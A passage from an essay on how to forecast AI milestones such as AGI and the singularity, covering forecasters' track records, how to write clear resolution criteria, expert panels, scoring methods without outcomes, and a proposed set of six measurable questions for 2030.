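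Under the original rules, a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could pass all four tests would be enough to resolve the Metaculus question. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said it had arrived, but neither made that kind of statement. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. That left no conditions that could prove them wrong. The Metaculus question had the opposite problem, because its conditions were so specific that AI could change the world without meeting them.

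### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions than anyone else discussed here, and many had dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. Readers can compare those descriptions with what happened, but they have to judge what counts as a match.

Kurzweil judged 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 to be correct, and 127 of 147 on a longer list. *Assessing Kurzweil* compared his scores with several independent ones and concluded that he could not claim an accuracy above 50%. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives their combined results.

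| Who graded | Predictions for | Right | Wrong | Impossible to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 2009 | 94% | 6% | None |
| Kurzweil, longer list | 2009 | 86% | 14% | None |
| Youtopia, the harshest independent graders | 2009 | 30% | 57% | About 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24%, half of it only "weakly true" | 67%, including 15% "weakly false" | 10% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains part of the difference. Of the 102 successes on the shorter list, he considered 13 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years of 2009. Without those 13, his score is 82%, still far above the independent scores, so most of the difference must come from what he accepted as a match.

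One of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 left a lot of room for interpretation. He had predicted that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, so convincing that people might not know whether the other person was in the room. A lenient grader could point out that people held meetings in virtual-reality headsets in 2019, but a strict one would point to the word "routinely". A forecaster who grades his own prediction knows what he had in mind in 1999, and may see a device that resembles it as a success.

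Independent graders needed rules to avoid the same problem. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were to judge only accuracy, however bold or trivial the prediction, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A prediction that something would happen in 2018 was false or weakly false if it happened a little later, but a prediction for "around 2018" could still count as true. These rules make grading more consistent, but they give safe predictions as much credit as daring ones. Borderline cases still made up about a tenth of the total in both years.

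Like OpenAI, Kurzweil had a financial stake in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* notes that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course. But people without a financial stake can also judge a forecast leniently, because anyone who has waited ten years for an event will be tempted to accept something close to it.

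### Forecasts that pointed in the right direction

A defender of loose forecasts can accept all these verdicts and still say that the forecasts were useful. In early 2025, when AI was writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code, someone who took Amodei seriously would have been better prepared for the next 14 months than someone who expected little change. *Assessing Kurzweil* also gives Kurzweil some credit for his predictions for 2009. It counts getting even 30% right as much better than chance, because a detailed prediction has far less than a 50% chance of coming true by luck, and it calls him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

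Grading forecasts only as right or wrong can also hide how useful they were. AI Forecast Ledger counted one success among five settled forecasts. Its four misses include Amodei's and one that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. These two get the same grade, even though AI was writing most of the code at one leading company within about a year of Amodei's deadline, while hospitals still employed radiologists long after 2021. Greenblatt instead estimated that Amodei had done a little over one bit worse than he would have himself, meaning that Greenblatt would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. The difference is real but modest, and one forecast is too few to show who is the better forecaster.

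The defence works less well when people disagree about speed. Greenblatt also expected AI to write more and more code, and he thought it plausible that AI would fully automate research engineering before 2029, although his median was around 2032. Amodei's company was predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Both men expected progress in the same direction, so being right about the direction was no reason to believe one over the other. Someone deciding whether to prepare for 2027 or 2032 needed an accurate date, which was what Amodei's forecast got wrong.

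Predicting the right direction of change is also a low standard for technology forecasts, because computers nearly always improve. Kurzweil was right that computers would become smaller, faster and more common between 1999 and 2019, but the volunteers judged two thirds of his predictions for 2019 wrong.

A forecaster who consistently predicts events too early can still be a good guide if readers know by how much. If Amodei's predictions repeatedly took two or three times as long to come true as he said, for example, readers could double or triple his future estimates. Working out that factor requires many forecasts and an accurate record of when each one came true. A forecaster who counts late or partial successes as hits won't provide that record.

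Greenblatt worried that his criticism would discourage company leaders from making specific predictions, since vague ones are harder to mark wrong. He therefore praised Amodei for making the forecast at all, and asked Anthropic for more forecasts with clear conditions and deadlines three to twelve months away.

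## How can a forecaster ask about a milestone that cannot yet be defined?

To test whether a question is clear enough to forecast, decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgement. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, wrote that the test's purpose is to make sure people know what they are talking about, whatever they then say about it.

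The question "Will the US economy grow by more than 10% in 2030?" nearly passes the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant would only have to ask which official estimate counts, since statisticians revise growth figures for years. The question "Will computing have reached the singularity or be close to that point by 2030?" fails badly. Even knowing every benchmark score and every line of code written that year, the clairvoyant would have to ask which event the forecaster meant, how near counts as close, and whether "by 2030" includes 2030 itself.

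Metaculus sets a similar standard for its questions. Everyone should agree, before and after the event, on which outcomes count. Without that agreement, a forecast is hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. It also describes how forecasters defend themselves when an event fails to occur, by saying that it almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The words "or be close to that point" build the "almost happened" defence into the forecast.

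### What a single probability hides

People often answer vague questions with a number. Suppose a forecaster is unsure what "the singularity" means and considers three readings. Each reading's weight is how likely the forecaster thinks it is, and all the numbers are invented.

| Reading | Weight | Probability by 2030 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least doubles the pace of AI research | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
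| AI designs its successors without human researchers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Economic growth passes 20% a year | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.45 |

The forecaster answers 45%, but does not think any of the three events has a 45% chance. If a judge were going to use those same weights to pick a reading, 45% would be the chance that the judge says yes. Without such a judge, the 45% is not a forecast of any event.

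The answer can also change without any news about AI. If a popular book persuades people that the singularity means the second reading, the weights might become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The total then falls to 33%, and someone following the forecast would think the outlook for AI had worsened.

A change in weights can hide real news. Suppose the forecaster also learns something that raises the probability of the second event from 30% to 50%. With the new weights, the total is 0.14 + 0.30 + 0.01, so the published number is again 45%, even though the forecaster is now much more confident that AI will design its own successors.

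Two people can also appear to agree when they don't. A second forecaster who gives 45% to each of the three events would publish the same number as the first, despite a 40-point disagreement about economic growth. Both could easily avoid this by publishing the three probabilities separately.

### Quantities, ladders and bundles

A forecaster can avoid choosing a threshold by predicting a quantity. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best model would score about 230 at the end of 2030, and at twice that pace about 286. A forecaster might give a median of 240 and a range of 215 to 300. Readers can then use this forecast to estimate the chance of reaching 250 or 280. But even an accurate forecast of an index may be of little use for predicting what people care about.

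A ladder of thresholds keeps each question a simple yes or no. For example, a forecaster could give a 60% chance that AI makes AI research at least twice as fast by 2030, 25% for at least five times and 10% for at least ten times. This implies a 35% chance of a speed-up between two and five times. Comparing the answers can also reveal mistakes, because a speed-up of at least five times can't be more likely than one of at least two. Some thresholds already have written definitions, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

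The rungs of the ladder should all measure the same thing. AI proved a famous conjecture before it could do office research to an employee's standard, though in 2020 it would have seemed sensible to put the office research on the lower rung.

A bundle combines several indicators into one question. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires AI to pass four tests, and the one involving an old video game has kept the question open. Requiring any three of the four would have made the question less dependent on a single test. If each test has an 80% chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 41%, while the chance of passing at least three is 82%. The real gap would be smaller, because AI that passes one test is more likely to pass the others. The drawback of requiring only three is that the test AI fails might be the important one, so the question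 writer should also publish the result of each test.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks what will follow if something else happens first. For example, if an AI designs its successor without human researchers before 2029, will US growth exceed 10% in any year before 2033? Two people who disagree about whether the first event will happen can still compare their views on its consequences. If the first event doesn't happen, the question is void and nobody gets a score, so someone who is sure it won't happen has little reason to think carefully about the answer.

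A pair of conditional questions can give a misleading measure of a policy's effect, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains. A forecaster might expect more deaths from COVID-19 if a government requires masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying. The forecaster could still be convinced that masks save lives.

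Limits on AI chips could produce the same confusion. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without limits, the chance of a runaway is 40% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow, and limits would halve both. Governments impose limits in 80% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. The chance of a runaway is then 18% when governments impose limits and about 11% when they don't, so limits appear to increase the danger even though they halve it in both cases.

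Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This removes the confusion, but only one of the two futures will occur, so nobody can check whether the estimated effect was right.

### The Metaculus parity question

A forecaster can also specify an experiment in detail. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, describes an exam in which a machine competes against three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers ask all four the same questions for two hours, choosing questions that favour the people. The contestants may use the internet but may not consult another person. A neutral third party marks the answers without knowing who wrote them, and the machine passes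 if it beats at least two of the students. About 2,800 forecasters have together put the chance that a machine will pass before 2040 at 96%.

This is far clearer than "human-level AI", but some details matter more than they seem to. A machine exactly as good as the students would be equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so it would pass half the time. The question also requires only one pass before 2040. If five teams ran the exam with independent results, such a machine would have a 97% chance of passing at least once. A stricter version would fix the number of attempts.

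The rules allow full use of the internet, a phrase that has changed its meaning since 2016. They rest on the assumption that the students can't reach the machine online, but search engines now answer questions with AI, so a student who looks something up may get an AI's answer. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a version of the same question with an earlier deadline, therefore bars the use of other AI systems. It still allows ordinary searches, but the organisers should remove AI-written answers from the results where they can.

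A milestone can also be missed because nobody attempts it, even when existing methods could reach it. In 2000, a forecaster might have predicted that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello better than any person after learning only from games against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero could very probably have produced such a program, but on a strict reading the prediction would be false if nobody had tried.

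Manifold's question resolves to yes if an AI passes the exam before 2030, and to no if a leading AI takes it in 2029 and fails. Otherwise, it resolves to its creator's own probability that an existing AI could pass, so a creator who was 85% sure would settle it at 85%. The creator has promised not to bet. The question will therefore always get an answer, but forecasters who doubt that anyone will hold the exam are mostly predicting one person's opinion.

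### Asking a panel

Some forecasters have proposed resolution councils, standing groups of experts who would rule on questions that fixed criteria can't settle. A council would spread responsibility for each ruling over several people. It could decide whether a new benchmark is as hard as one that people have stopped using, or whether the AI of 2020 could have mastered Othello.

Naming a panel also helps a question pass the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant has no judgement and can't say whether a system "really" counts as AGI, but does know how five named people will vote. However, the forecast is then partly about those five people. Written guidance makes their votes easier to predict, especially if it includes examples of cases that would and wouldn't count.

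Several judges are also more reliable than one if their mistakes are independent. If each has a 20% chance of misapplying the guidance, a majority of three misapplies it about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. A larger panel doesn't help if its members share the same bias, as they might if they all worked for AI companies.

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have a panel decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. A great deal of money depended on the decision, because their agreement would then end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but gives no way to measure "most". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the companies' attempts to make this precise. Their 2023 agreement reportedly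 defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit, but a company might earn as much from an excellent product that was nowhere near AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel would have protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. But the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it offered no protection if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it.

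The arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the panel, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel no longer exists and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce reaching AGI. A bet made in late 2025 on the panel's verdict would have had no one to settle it by spring, so a question that relies on a panel should specify who takes over if the panel disappears.

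### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Tournaments often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects an average score of 0.16 from saying so and 0.17 from exaggerating to 90%, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

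When forecasters can choose their questions, the Brier score gives them a reason to skip uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of 45% scores about 0.25 on average, which would make their record worse. Many of the most useful questions about the singularity fall in this range, so a tournament should require everyone to answer every question.

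Some questions can't be scored in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. The event may be decades away, or it may make the reward worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an adviser who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy and will be paid only if the firm survives. The adviser does best by reporting zero risk. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, because forecasters couldn't spend prize money afterwards. The money might also be pointless after a singularity that brought extreme prosperity.

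Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. People who expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly have a reason to do the same, since that is the best way to predict its median.

In a randomised test with 1,284 participants, people who predicted other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people whose rewards depended on the real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers, and could expect superforecasters to know more than they did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method works when the two groups are equally skilled.

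Forecasters can also agree on an answer without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A quick search suggests 100 million, and careful work suggests 500 million. If everyone gets a prize for agreeing, all three can report 100 million, and none of them gains by doing more work. The remedy is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent.

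Inside knowledge is a more serious problem for forecasts about AI. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster who knows the fact can safely use it. But an outsider's chance of learning an unpublished laboratory result might be 0.1%. The whole team would then miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who knew the result would score better by ignoring it.

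In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn a bonus. Suppose 30% of experts say that AI research could sustain its own acceleration, but on average the experts predicted that only 20% would. "Yes" then earns a bonus even though most experts said no. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each person can expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

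Lehmann finds that most experiments on the truth serum tested a simpler method, in which researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how. This often works. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those told that honesty paid said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. But the claim isn't always true, because participants can sometimes earn more by coordinating on a false answer. In a test of a related method, players learned to do this and were less truthful than people paid a fixed fee.

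*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that may close at random after any forecast. It then pays nearly everyone according to how close they came to the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen the others' predictions and may know something more, so the final forecast can be used in place of the true outcome.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and does not yet recommend them, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Scoring forecasts against real outcomes is better wherever those outcomes are available. Even a small chance of scoring is enough. If a forecast has a 10% chance of being scored, every expected reward is ten times smaller, but an honest forecast still has the highest expected reward.

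These methods do not solve the problem of an undefined question, either. Two groups predicting each other's probability of "the singularity" would also have to guess what the other meant by the word. If both groups answered 45%, they might agree only because they had read the same books.

### The 2030 forecast as six questions

A forecaster can make a vague forecast more precise without losing its subject by replacing it with several questions. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends a portfolio of questions because rigorous answers to the most important ones may take decades. The six questions below replace the forecast that "by 2030 computing will have reached the singularity or be close to that point". In these questions, "by 2030" means by the end of 31 December 2030.

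Three of the questions need a panel. The forecast's organiser would name five members and two substitutes before anyone makes a prediction. No member or substitute could have a financial interest in an AI company or bet on the questions. The panel would decide by majority and publish its reasons by 30 June 2031.

| Question | Measure and source | Judge | Deadline | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
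| 1. How capable is the best public AI? | Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as published by Epoch AI | The organiser reads off the number | Models released by 31 December 2030, with scores published by 31 March 2031 | Use the central estimate and ignore the margin of error |
| 2. Does AI make AI research at least 2, 5 or 10 times as fast? | Progress at any one company over 12 months, compared with the same staff and chips without AI; company records and outside reviews | Panel | The 12 months end by 31 December 2030 | Each threshold resolves to the share of members who think the company probably reached it |
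| 3. Has AI built a better AI without human researchers? | An AI plans, trains and tests a successor that beats it on secret tests, with no more computing power for training; training records | Panel | Successor finished by 31 December 2030 | Human help rules out a yes only if the successor would probably have been no better without it |
| 4. Does acceleration sustain itself when computing power is constant? | Time that each of five doublings in software efficiency takes; the experiment described below | Panel | Fifth doubling by 31 December 2030 | Yes if the fifth takes less than 80% as long as the first, no if it takes at least as long, and 50% in between |
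| 5. Has economic growth taken off? | US output, adjusted for inflation, is at least 10% above its previous annual record; Bureau of Economic Analysis | The organiser reads off the number | Any year from 2027 to 2030, using the first full-year estimate | Round to one decimal place and ignore later revisions |
| 6. Has progress become too fast to predict? | In January 2030, 30 superforecasters give 80% ranges for 50 published measures of AI and science at the end of the year; at least half fall outside the group's median range | The organiser counts the misses | Values for 31 December 2030, published by 31 March 2031 | Leave out any measure that nobody publishes; exactly half counts as yes |

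The fifth question compares output with its previous record so that a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. The sixth tests Vinge's idea of a horizon. If the forecasters' ranges were accurate, about ten of the 50 results would fall outside them, so 25 would be a striking failure. But one large surprise could affect many of the measures at once, so the organiser should choose measures from different fields. The forecasters' pay should also depend on a score that penalises wide ranges, since otherwise they could give ranges wide enough to include almost any result.

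The fourth question needs an experiment because AI companies keep buying chips. Their ordinary records mix the effect of better AI with that of more computing power. The experiment would work like this:

1. A laboratory sets aside a fixed number of chips, which must both run the AI researchers and test their ideas.
2. The AI researchers look for ways to train a model to a fixed score on secret tests with less computing power. No people help them, and no new data or methods come in from outside.
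3. Each time they double the efficiency, the laboratory uses the new methods to build and run the next generation of AI researchers on the same chips.
4. A second team works on an equal number of chips, but keeps the original AI researchers throughout.
5. The organisers record how long each doubling takes.

In the simple model with λ = 1, the result depends on r, the returns to research. If r is 1.2, the fifth doubling takes 63% as long as the first. If r is 1, it takes just as long, and if r is 0.7, 3.3 times as long. An r between 1 and about 1.09 falls in the borderline range, where measurement errors could easily reverse the result.

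Comparing the two teams shows whether feedback caused the speedup. If both teams speed up equally, the likely cause is a run of easy discoveries. If only the first team speeds up, the cause is probably better AI researchers. The panel should require this difference before it rules yes.

The deadline is tight because five doublings take about two years if r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, so the experiment would have to begin by the end of 2028. If no laboratory runs it in time, the question could resolve to the panel's median probability that the AI of December 2030 would have passed, much like the rule on Manifold.

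A yes answer would show that acceleration had sustained itself through a 32-fold gain in efficiency. The acceleration could still fade later, as the gains of METR's agents did in the NanoGPT experiment. A no answer from a small experiment would also be inconclusive, because some methods may help only with large models.

A forecaster who wants to keep the original words can decide in advance which answers would justify them. For example, computing could count as having reached the singularity if the answers to questions 4 and 6 are both yes. Otherwise, it could count as close if AI has built a better successor by itself or if most of the panel thinks AI has made research at least five times as fast. Readers who prefer a different rule can apply it to the same six answers.

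### Gaming, secret models and discontinued benchmarks

Companies can influence several of these answers. The index score is the easiest to influence, because a company can train its models heavily on the kinds of test the index includes. The third and fourth questions use secret tests for this reason.

A company might also want to avoid a yes to the third question, because a yes could bring unwelcome regulation. If any human involvement ruled out a yes, the company could have an employee choose one unimportant setting. The borderline rule prevents this by counting human help only if it made a difference, although the panel has to judge what would have happened without it.

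In the fixed-chip experiment, a laboratory that wanted the answer to be yes could hide some improvements it already knew about and release them near the end. To prevent this, the laboratory should have to give both teams its best existing methods at the start, and an outside reviewer would need access to its internal records to confirm that it did.

Secret models affect the first question least, because it covers only public ones. Its answer may lag well behind the models companies have privately, as it would have in 2026, when Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2. Secrecy lowers the chance of a yes on the second and third questions, because the panel may not learn of the event in time. Forecasters should publish the chance that the event happens separately from the chance that the panel would learn of it, so that readers can distinguish the forecasters' view of AI from their view of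 corporate secrecy.

If a company refuses to open its records, the panel should rule on the evidence it has and say how confident it is. If new evidence in 2033 shows that the ruling was wrong, the panel's host should publish a correction, but the original ruling should still decide the scores, because otherwise no forecast would ever be final.

Benchmarks may also change or disappear before 2031. If Epoch AI changes the scale of its index, the organiser can convert new scores using two reference models. Suppose these models scored 150 and 174 on the old scale and score 50 and 62 on the new one. Each new point is then worth two old ones, so a new score of 80 becomes 210. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, the organiser could use another that covers at least 20 of the same models and convert its scores in the same way. If there is no such index, the first question should be void, because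 the end of a benchmark is not evidence that AI has stopped improving.
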